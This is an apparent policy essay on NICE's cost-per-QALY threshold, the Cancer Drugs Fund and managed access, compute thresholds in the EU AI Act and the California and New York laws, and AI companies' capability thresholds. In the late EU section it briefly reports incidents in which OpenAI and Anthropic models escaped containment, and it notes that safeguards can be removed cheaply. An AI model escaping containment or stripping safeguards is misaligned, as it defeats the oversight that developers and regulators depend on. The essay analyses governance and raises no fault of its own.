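The change also affects what committees assume about the NHS. NICE still asks them to consider the care that a recommendation displaces, "albeit at a higher value". At the bottom of the range, the assumed loss to other patients from each £1 million spent on a drug fell from 50 QALYs to 40, although hospitals were no less productive after the change on 1 April. It would be clearer to publish an estimate of the displaced health separately from the extra amount that ministers choose to pay to support industry. The same problem could arise if regulators define risk thresholds for AI, as Koessler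 and colleagues propose, because they could have the legitimacy to set a threshold without knowing how much harm it allows.

### What ministers cannot direct

Ministers can now set the threshold, but the law still forbids them to direct the substance of NICE's guidance. They cannot order a committee to approve lecanemab or to accept Eisai's estimate of what an infusion costs. NICE also keeps control of its other methods. The government rejected a request from some respondents to let ministers lower the discount rate, which would make drugs whose benefits come much later look better value.

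Under this division, politicians whom voters can remove make the political choice, and a committee that has read the evidence judges each drug. It also prevents a minister from rescuing a single product, because a higher threshold would raise the price the NHS will pay for every drug in the programme.

Little in the arrangement limits what threshold ministers can choose. DHSC accepts that ministers must act fairly and reasonably under public law, and says they intend to consult interested parties "as appropriate". NICE may still consult on how to carry out a direction, as it did in January 2026. But the government did not commit to publishing an estimate of the health displaced or to reviewing the threshold at set intervals. DHSC expects the threshold to change very rarely, but the tariff promise could expire after three years, and the next negotiation may bring pressure for another increase.

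### Exceptions and the public's part in them

The range has never been a strict limit. Zamora and Towse cite evidence that more than 40% of submissions to NICE had ICERs above £30,000.

Under NICE's manual, a committee can also give extra weight to severe disease by multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much health patients with the condition would otherwise lose. With the higher weight, the half a QALY from the £15,000 drug counts as 0.85, and its ICER falls from £30,000 to about £17,600. The weighting alone moves the drug from inside the old range to below it. For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000, which ministers left unchanged in 2026. It can also accept a higher price where a disease involves significant health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease.

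Claxton and colleagues argue that any such weight should apply to health displaced as well as health gained. The patients who lose care may be severely ill too, but because nobody knows who they are, their QALYs get no extra weight.

The public has had some say in these exceptions. NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002, and in 2008 most of its members wanted NICE to take the severity of illness into account. The values for the EQ-5D come from a survey in which people rate states of health but don't debate what the NHS should pay. Only 47 of the 203 responses to the consultation on the threshold came from people giving a personal view. Neither the survey nor the consultation asked anyone how much of other patients' health they would give up for a new drug.

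## Approving medicines while evidence is still being collected

One member of the imaginary committee in the first section doubted the trial but wanted to fund the drug for a few years while the company gathered better data. Managed access lets NICE agree to this, on condition that it appraises the drug again at the end. If the drug turns out to be poor value, other patients will have lost care in the meantime. The arrangement therefore depends on the evidence arriving and on NICE still being able to refuse a drug that patients are already taking.

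### What the agreement must settle

If the committee cannot make an ordinary recommendation, NICE's manual allows managed access on three conditions. The medicine must have a plausible chance of being cost-effective at the price already agreed, so one that is simply too expensive does not qualify. Trials or use in practice must be able to produce evidence that could support a recommendation. It must also be feasible to collect that evidence within five years without undue burden.

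The company has to propose managed access, with a data collection plan and a price. NICE's staff check whether the plan is likely to produce enough evidence and whether collection can start as soon as patients get the drug. If the committee agrees, the company drafts a data collection agreement, which NICE publishes with the final draft guidance. It sets out:

- the clinical uncertainties that the committee identified
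- which patients can have the drug
- the outcome data that could support a recommendation
- the sources of those data
- how long collection will last
- the analyses that the company must produce.

A group with members from NICE, NHS England, the company and the organisations that hold the data monitors progress. Agreements longer than two years may also have a midpoint review, which can lead to an early re-appraisal.

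When a period of managed access ends, NICE carries out a new appraisal. The committee can recommend the drug or refuse it, but it cannot grant a second period. If the company submits no evidence, NICE withdraws its guidance, and the company must explain itself at a meeting with patient and professional organisations.

### The first Cancer Drugs Fund

These rules are largely a response to an earlier scheme that had few of them. The government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund in October 2010, after a report found that Britain used new cancer drugs at about 45% of the average rate in similar countries. The fund paid for drugs that NICE had rejected or had not yet appraised. Ministers meant it to last only until they introduced a new system for pricing drugs, but they never did.

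The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) reports that the fund had cost £968 million by March 2015 and that 74,380 patients had been approved for treatment. Annual spending reached £416 million in 2014–15, 48% over budget. As a result, NHS England postponed some spending on primary care. Outsiders can rarely see what spending on a drug has displaced, but in this case they could.

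The health department knew from the start that it needed data on how patients fared, but hospitals did not have to supply any until April 2014. In the following year, 93% of the records they sent had no summary of the outcome. The national database also could not distinguish the fund's patients from others on chemotherapy. After more than four years, nobody knew how much longer patients had lived because of the drugs.

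The National Audit Office cites a rough estimate by Claxton's team at York, who assumed that the drugs extended life by three months on average. On that basis the fund gained about 3,000 QALYs in 2013–14, when it cost £231 million:

£231,000,000 ÷ 3,000 = £77,000 per QALY

The York team thought the same money could have produced five times as much health elsewhere in the NHS.

In *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (2017), Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues evaluated the 47 uses of drugs that the fund covered in January 2015. Only 18 had evidence of a statistically significant gain in survival, typically of about three months. NICE had previously rejected 26 of the 47. A drug that doesn't extend life may still be worth having if it relieves symptoms, but only 23 of the uses met the criteria on one professional society's scale of clinical benefit, and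 only nine met those on another's. They concluded that the fund had not delivered meaningful value to patients or society.

### What happened after the 2016 redesign

In July 2016, NHS England relaunched the Cancer Drugs Fund as a managed access scheme, and NICE began to appraise all new cancer drugs. Data collection would normally take up to two years. A separate Innovative Medicines Fund later extended the approach to other diseases.

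Most drugs have left the new fund with a positive decision. *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right* (Kang and Cairns, 2022) reviewed the first 24 to complete a re-appraisal. NICE recommended 21 and did not recommend three, one of them because the company chose not to make a case. *Bridging the Uncertainty* (Afsardeir, 2025), a conference abstract from a consultancy, counted 23 positive decisions and one negative between February 2022 and March 2025. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. *Cancer* (Merron, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, put NICE's rate of positive decisions after managed access at 96%. That is slightly above the 91% for all the medicines NICE evaluates, even though NICE had initially found the evidence for these drugs too weak.

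The new data settled the original questions much less often. Afsardeir found that only five of the 24 drugs had no substantial uncertainty left. *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, a preliminary study by Okediji, Austin and colleagues at NICE, examined 12 randomly chosen drugs whose agreements named 30 uncertainties. By re-appraisal, 11 were resolved, 5 were partly resolved and 14 were unresolved.

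The most common problem at entry was that too few trial patients had died to estimate long-term survival. Longer follow-up of the same trials often helped. Routine NHS treatment records, which officials had promoted as a major benefit of the redesign, helped little. Kang and Cairns found that nine of the 24 re-appraisals did not use them in the economic analysis. For avelumab, a drug for a rare skin cancer, the records covered 52 patients for a median of 6 months, while the trial covered 116 for 16 months. The records also lack a randomised comparison group and do not show when a cancer progresses.

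The routine records were more useful where the trials were weak. Ibrutinib, for a rare blood cancer, had entered the fund based on a trial with 63 patients and no comparison group. The NHS then collected records on 823 patients. The committee considered these records more relevant than the updated trial data and declined to recommend the drug.

It is hard to explain why so many drugs pass when so many questions remain open, because the counts are consistent with several explanations. Afsardeir found that companies estimated similar QALY gains at entry and exit, which suggests that the early predictions were about right, although the companies produced both sets of figures. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, thinks committees have perhaps relied too much on the fund to delay routine approval. A company can also lower its price at the re-appraisal, so a positive decision may depend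 more on a discount than on the data. Committees may also find it harder to refuse a drug that doctors are used to prescribing.

The fund may also affect what companies submit. Kang (2025), in *An assessment of the maturity*, estimated that the share of cancer appraisals with highly immature survival data rose from 25% before the redesign to 40% after it, but the increase could be due to chance or to faster licensing by medicines regulators. Managed access at least guarantees that such drugs are appraised again. NICE rarely re-appraises drugs it recommends outside the scheme, as *Prevalence of Immature Survival Data* points out, so a mistake based on early data may never be discovered.

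### What it is worth to know the answer first

Economists measure the benefit of further research by how much it would improve the decision, which they call the value of information. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of gaining 1,000 QALYs across all patients over the next ten years, and a 40% chance of losing 800 because it displaces better care. If the NHS funds it now and never reconsiders, the average result is:

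(0.6 × 1,000) − (0.4 × 800) = 280 QALYs

This is better than nothing, so a committee that had to decide once and for all should say yes. If it could learn the truth first, it would fund the treatment only if it was good:

(0.6 × 1,000) + (0.4 × 0) = 600 QALYs

Perfect information is therefore worth 600 − 280 = 320 QALYs, less the cost of waiting for it. No study can be worth more than that, and a fallible one is worth less. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the committee follows the result, the average is:

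(0.6 × 0.8 × 1,000) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 800) = 416 QALYs

This study is worth 136 QALYs before counting any delay. Suppose it takes three years, the gains and losses build up evenly over the ten years, and patients go without the treatment in the meantime. The NHS then gets seven-tenths of the 416, or about 291. That is barely more than the 280 from funding the treatment immediately, so even an informative study may not be worth waiting for.

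Managed access tries to avoid the delay by funding the treatment during the study. With a three-year study that always gives the right answer, the options compare as follows:

| Decision | QALYs if the treatment is good (60%) | QALYs if it is poor (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund permanently now | 1,000 | −800 | 280 |
| Wait three years, then fund if good | 700 | 0 | 420 |
| Fund now, stop after three years if poor | 1,000 | −240 | 504 |

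Funding now with an exit is the best choice here, provided that the exit works.

NICE's manual lets external assessment groups analyse the value of reducing uncertainty when they compare several medicines at once. But a committee can agree to managed access without estimating how many QALYs the additional evidence would be worth.

### When approval should wait

Let p be the probability that, if the treatment is poor, the study shows this and the NHS then stops funding it. Stopping after three years avoids 560 of the 800 QALYs that a poor treatment would lose, and the treatment is poor 40% of the time, so the average result of funding it now becomes:

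280 + (0.4 × 560 × p) = 280 + 224p

Waiting gives 420, so funding now is better only if p is above 140 ÷ 224, or about 63%. If the NHS would find it very hard to drop the treatment, it should wait, even though the treatment is more likely to be good than bad. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that release a model in stages, if they cannot withdraw it later.

Some costs are also impossible to recover. The NHS would have to build an infusion service for the Alzheimer's drugs, for example, and it could not get back everything it spent if it later stopped using them. By waiting, it would pay for the service only if the drugs proved worthwhile.

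Approval can also prevent the study, which reduces p to zero. Patients who can get a drug from the NHS have less reason to join a trial that may give them the older treatment, and a company with permanent funding has little reason to pay for a trial that could go against it. Under the manual, a committee considering limiting a treatment to research must consider how its recommendation would affect the feasibility of that research. It must also weigh the benefit to today's patients against the benefit to future patients of a decision based on better evidence.

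Managed access preserves the company's incentive to collect evidence, because the funding is temporary. It does less to help trials recruit patients, which may be one reason the most useful evidence has come from longer follow-up of existing trials. A drug that still needs a new randomised trial is a much weaker candidate for managed access.

### Removing a drug that patients already take

The old fund showed how difficult withdrawal can be. Its managers always had the power to remove drugs, but they did not use that power to control costs until 2015. That January, NHS England announced that it would drop 25 of the 85 uses on its list. Companies appealed, which delayed some removals, and applications for some of the drugs rose before the deadline. Nineteen uses came off the list in March. NHS England had hoped that removals and discounts would save £80 million the following year, but by July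 it expected to overspend by £70 million.

It also had little new evidence to cite. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the January list included 13 uses of four widely requested drugs for which the evidence of benefit was insufficient and had not changed since the fund first accepted them. Patients could reasonably ask why the same data were no longer good enough.

Supporters of managed access can reply that the agreements set the exit terms in advance. The company knows when the re-appraisal will happen and what data it must provide, and it cannot ask for an extension. It also has to accept a temporary price. The antibiotic contracts similarly require a case for continuing, because they end after three years unless NHS England extends them. If NICE refuses a drug after managed access, existing patients can stay on it but new patients cannot start. This makes refusal easier, but the NHS keeps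 paying for a treatment that NICE considers poor value, so the loss does not stop as abruptly as it does in the table.

The reply is good on timing and procedure. But the agreement does not have to state what result would lead to a refusal, so a committee can still decide that the remaining doubt is tolerable. The standard can also change, because NICE normally applies the methods in force when the re-appraisal begins. Until 2022, one rule allowed ICERs of up to £50,000 for some treatments at the end of life. NICE then replaced that rule with the current weights for severe disease. A drug that entered the fund under the old rule could therefore fail under the new one, even if the evidence of how well it works has not changed. Since April 2026, the higher threshold has also made it possible for a drug to pass on evidence that would previously have been insufficient.

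## Compute thresholds in European and American law

The compute thresholds in AI law date from 2023 and have stayed the same, although the models have changed a great deal. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must assess and manage the model's risks, or at least publish how it does so. None of the three laws forbids the company to train or sell the model just because it is above the threshold, and the company still largely decides how much risk is acceptable.

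### How to count training compute

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, predicting what comes next takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

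Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European threshold and less than half the American one.

A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware. With 16,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model of this size would take about 68 days and would pass 10^25 FLOP after 18 days.

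The company knows most of these figures before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips and choose the model's size. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the AI Act's preamble assumes companies plan their computing in advance and so know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. Tests of dangerous capabilities can't give such early notice, because they need a model to test.

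The formula covers only the main training run. *Recital 111*, an explanatory note to the Act, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's law counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute because the model attempts many problems and learns from its successes.

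Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the European threshold. If the model then writes 10 trillion tokens while practising, at two operations per parameter for each token, it uses another 2 × 10^24 operations. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, even before counting the computation used to adjust the model after each attempt.

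### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order in October 2023. Companies using more computation than that to train a model had to report the model, their security measures and their safety test results to the government. The threshold was temporary, to be used until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, and the order gave no calculation to support it. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York kept the 10^26 threshold.

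Recital 111 sets out the European reasoning. Systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the EU's market, public health, safety or society, come from particularly high capabilities. People may fully understand those capabilities only after a model's release, but compute gives a rough indication beforehand. The drafters therefore chose an "initial threshold" and expected the Commission to adjust it. The recital does not explain why they chose 10^25 rather than half or twice that.

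An earlier set of answers from the European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describes the threshold's purpose as capturing the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. The threshold roughly matched the compute used to train the leading models of 2023. NICE's first threshold range was similarly based on its committees' past decisions. Neither was derived from a measurement of harm.

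The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the most advanced models improve, a model that once qualified may no longer do so, even though its capabilities have not changed. The Commission's 2024 answers partly justify this on the grounds that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. But society may adapt more slowly than the models improve.

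### The European procedure, step by step

The model in the example above would use a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, so this model would count as one with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission takes 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model qualifies.

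The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Article 52*, also in the European Commission's text, lets the company argue for an exception in the notification, but it has to show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. It could argue, for instance, that its model is well behind the current leading models.

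The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that if officials accept the argument, the extra duties end when they inform the company, and that if they reject it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A company that delays its safety work while it waits is therefore taking a risk, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply.

Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, sets out the extra duties. The company must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and other cyberattacks.

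A model below the threshold can receive the same duties if the Commission designates it. Annex XIII, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, requires officials to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, which may include biological sequences
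- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight the criteria or set a passing score. A small model that is very good at planning cyberattacks could qualify on the fifth criterion, while a less capable one that half of Europe's firms depend on could qualify on the sixth. The Commission therefore has a good deal of discretion, much as NICE's committees do when an ICER falls within the range.

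The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* reproduces a rule that at least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree. After informing a board of member states' representatives, the Commission may demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to act on the alert.

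A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission reviews its own decision in this procedure, whereas NICE's appeal panel has a majority of outsiders. A company can still challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Under Article 52, only the provider has a right to ask for a reassessment. The Commission has to publish only a list of the models with systemic risk, not a company's argument for an exception or its own reasons for accepting that argument, so outsiders could see that a model was missing from the list without learning why.

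Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It can do this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. But the Commission itself decides when an amendment is necessary, and the Act sets no timetable for doing so.

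### Risk criteria under the Code of Practice

The Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the relevant companies have signed it.

Under the Code, a company first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each risk, it sets measurable tiers defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company can use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk, but must justify them.

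Under the Code, a company also has to add a safety margin for the weaknesses of its tests and for abilities that may emerge later. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it completes 50% of the tasks in a cyberattack test. If the testers think their results may understate the model's ability by ten percentage points, the company should act at 40%. The Code does not set the 50% threshold or the size of the margin.

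The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. It gives its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The public may see only summaries, which the Code requires only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

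The Code also covers who inside a company makes these judgements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report finds this part of the Code most in need of clarification and provides a checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. Separating these roles should make it harder for product managers to approve their own risk estimates, but all four roles can still belong to people whose employer wants to release the model.

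Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would not tell companies what to choose.

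This would be a modest improvement. A common list would show, for example, that one company stops testing after two weeks and another after two months. NICE's reference case serves a similar purpose, but it also prescribes a method that every company must include. Without a prescribed method, a regulator could compare the companies' choices but would have no results from a common method to compare.

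### California and New York

California's law has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, but its fullest duties apply only to those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

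*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident involving specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This is close to a risk threshold, but it specifies the size of the harm and not its probability. Companies set their own capability thresholds and explain them in their frameworks.

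A large developer that does not follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause deployment at a specific test score. The company can also revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

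New York's original RAISE Act used a different test, combining the threshold of 10^26 with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

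*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that New York adopted California's $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the act's maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk, another law firm.

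| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main enforcers | AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
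| Enforcement begins | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The penalties differ enormously in scale. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion.

The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded company with nothing yet to sell could train an extremely capable model without having to publish a framework. New York's original cost test would have covered such a company.

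California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour compute, because a company can plan how much it will use and an outsider can roughly estimate the amount from the company's hardware. The European duty to amend has no fixed date, but the Commission can make changes itself rather than only recommend them.

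### The laws at the end of 2026

France and Germany pressed for a higher European threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. That November, CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, complained that the EU's simplification package had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

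The simplifications became law that summer as the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026). They postponed rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act's text as of 27 July 2026, which includes these amendments, still set the threshold at 10^25.

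If the Commission leaves the threshold where it is, companies may increasingly rely on their right to argue for an exception. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the world's best in 2023, but by 2026 it would probably be well behind. Article 52 describes successful arguments as exceptional, but with tens of models over the threshold, officials could spend much of their time deciding which ones qualify for an exception.

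The Commission's unit that evaluates AI models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, gain access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines and order a model off the market. It prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

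The European Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions no qualified alert or designation. The panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. Officials asked about all such incidents, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

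These cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, which no compute threshold can settle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the answer is uncertain. The duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include using a model internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A company could argue that a research model meets neither condition, however much compute it used. An argument for coverage is that Article 55 refers expressly to risks from a model's development. The case for coverage is stronger if the company later sells the model in Europe, but an agent can attack a hospital's computers before the company decides whether to release it.

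On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and there was no federal legislation as of March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's amendments came more than three months after the order and copied California's definitions, which weakened the complaint that companies would have to obey fifty different laws.

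### What compute fails to measure

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argues that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning all undermine the European threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied a well-known example in December 2024. Its V3 model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

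This is a third of the European threshold, yet the model performed about as well as some leading American models of the time.

As training becomes more efficient, whether a compute threshold should fall or rise depends on its purpose. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, so a threshold meant to catch that ability should fall. But companies have also bought far more computing power, so a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise. France, Germany and the trade group have the better reading of the Act, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Their reading doesn't make the older ability any safer, though, and cheaper training puts it within reach of more people.

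Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a company trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 6 × 10^22. Both count toward the threshold under Recital 111, but together they reach only about a fifth of it. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the large model, which might have been a hundred times that total. The Commission's guidelines treat efficient variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose models too, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Such variants are therefore subject to the Act's basic duties, but not necessarily to those for systemic risk.

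Modern models can also do better by working on a problem for longer. A model uses a thousand times as much compute to write a million tokens before answering as it does to write a thousand, and the thresholds do not count this compute. The omission matters less because the thresholds do count reinforcement learning, which companies usually use to teach models to reason at length. But a user who spends more money on each answer can still get abilities that the training figure would not suggest.

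Some dangerous models may fall outside the laws. A model trained only on the genomes of viruses is not general-purpose, so neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's law would cover it, however capable it was. Biden's lower threshold for biological models addressed this gap, but it ended with his order. The EU's rules can also miss modifications that use little compute. Someone who alters an existing model normally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards, or training it to find software flaws, can take a tiny fraction of that.

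Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Koessler and colleagues recommend compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve closer attention. A filter can be crude if it is easy to apply and somebody corrects its mistakes. The European law allows for such corrections, since a company can argue that its large model is harmless and the Commission can designate a small one that is not. The JRC (2025), the Commission's in-house research service, also assembled a pool of experts to work out how to classify models, and one of their six reports deals with compute thresholds.

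The reply works better for large models than for small ones. A company whose model is above the threshold has to notify regulators and has good reason to supply evidence that the model is harmless, but nobody has to be told when a model below the threshold becomes good at cyberattacks. The AI Office can ask for technical documents once it suspects a problem, but it has only a small staff and a panel a few months old to help it find one.

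SB 53 has no second stage. Unless the legislature changes the definition, a company whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP has no obligations under the act, even if tests show that the model can break into a power grid.

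## How AI companies set capability thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them

A capability threshold can identify a model that is able to break into a power grid, however little compute its developer used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each included such thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but European and American law now partly governs them. Each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own models against them and can rewrite the policy afterwards, whereas NICE's process divides such jobs among several bodies.

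### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It worries that very fast progress could bring every other danger, such as help with biological weapons, before anyone has prepared for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the threshold as met in either of two situations:

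- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI capabilities as a whole improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

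Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding test than it sounds. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9-fold growth in one year

9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in two years

To double the rate, the company would have to achieve the 81-fold growth in a single year. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because research also depends on things like how many experiments the company's chips can run.

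Anthropic explains why it watches the speed of research, but gives no calculation showing that the danger becomes serious at a doubling. It acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

Anthropic reports on its thresholds in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

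Anthropic publishes the report with redactions, which it must disclose, and shows the full version to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text with a list of the differences. The policy does not provide for public consultation.

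Anthropic must get an outside review of the Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that the company itself has judged to be over the research threshold. So if it judges a model to be below the threshold, it doesn't have to get an outside check of that judgment. The trust can still ask for a review, and Anthropic has obtained some that the rule did not require.

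### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

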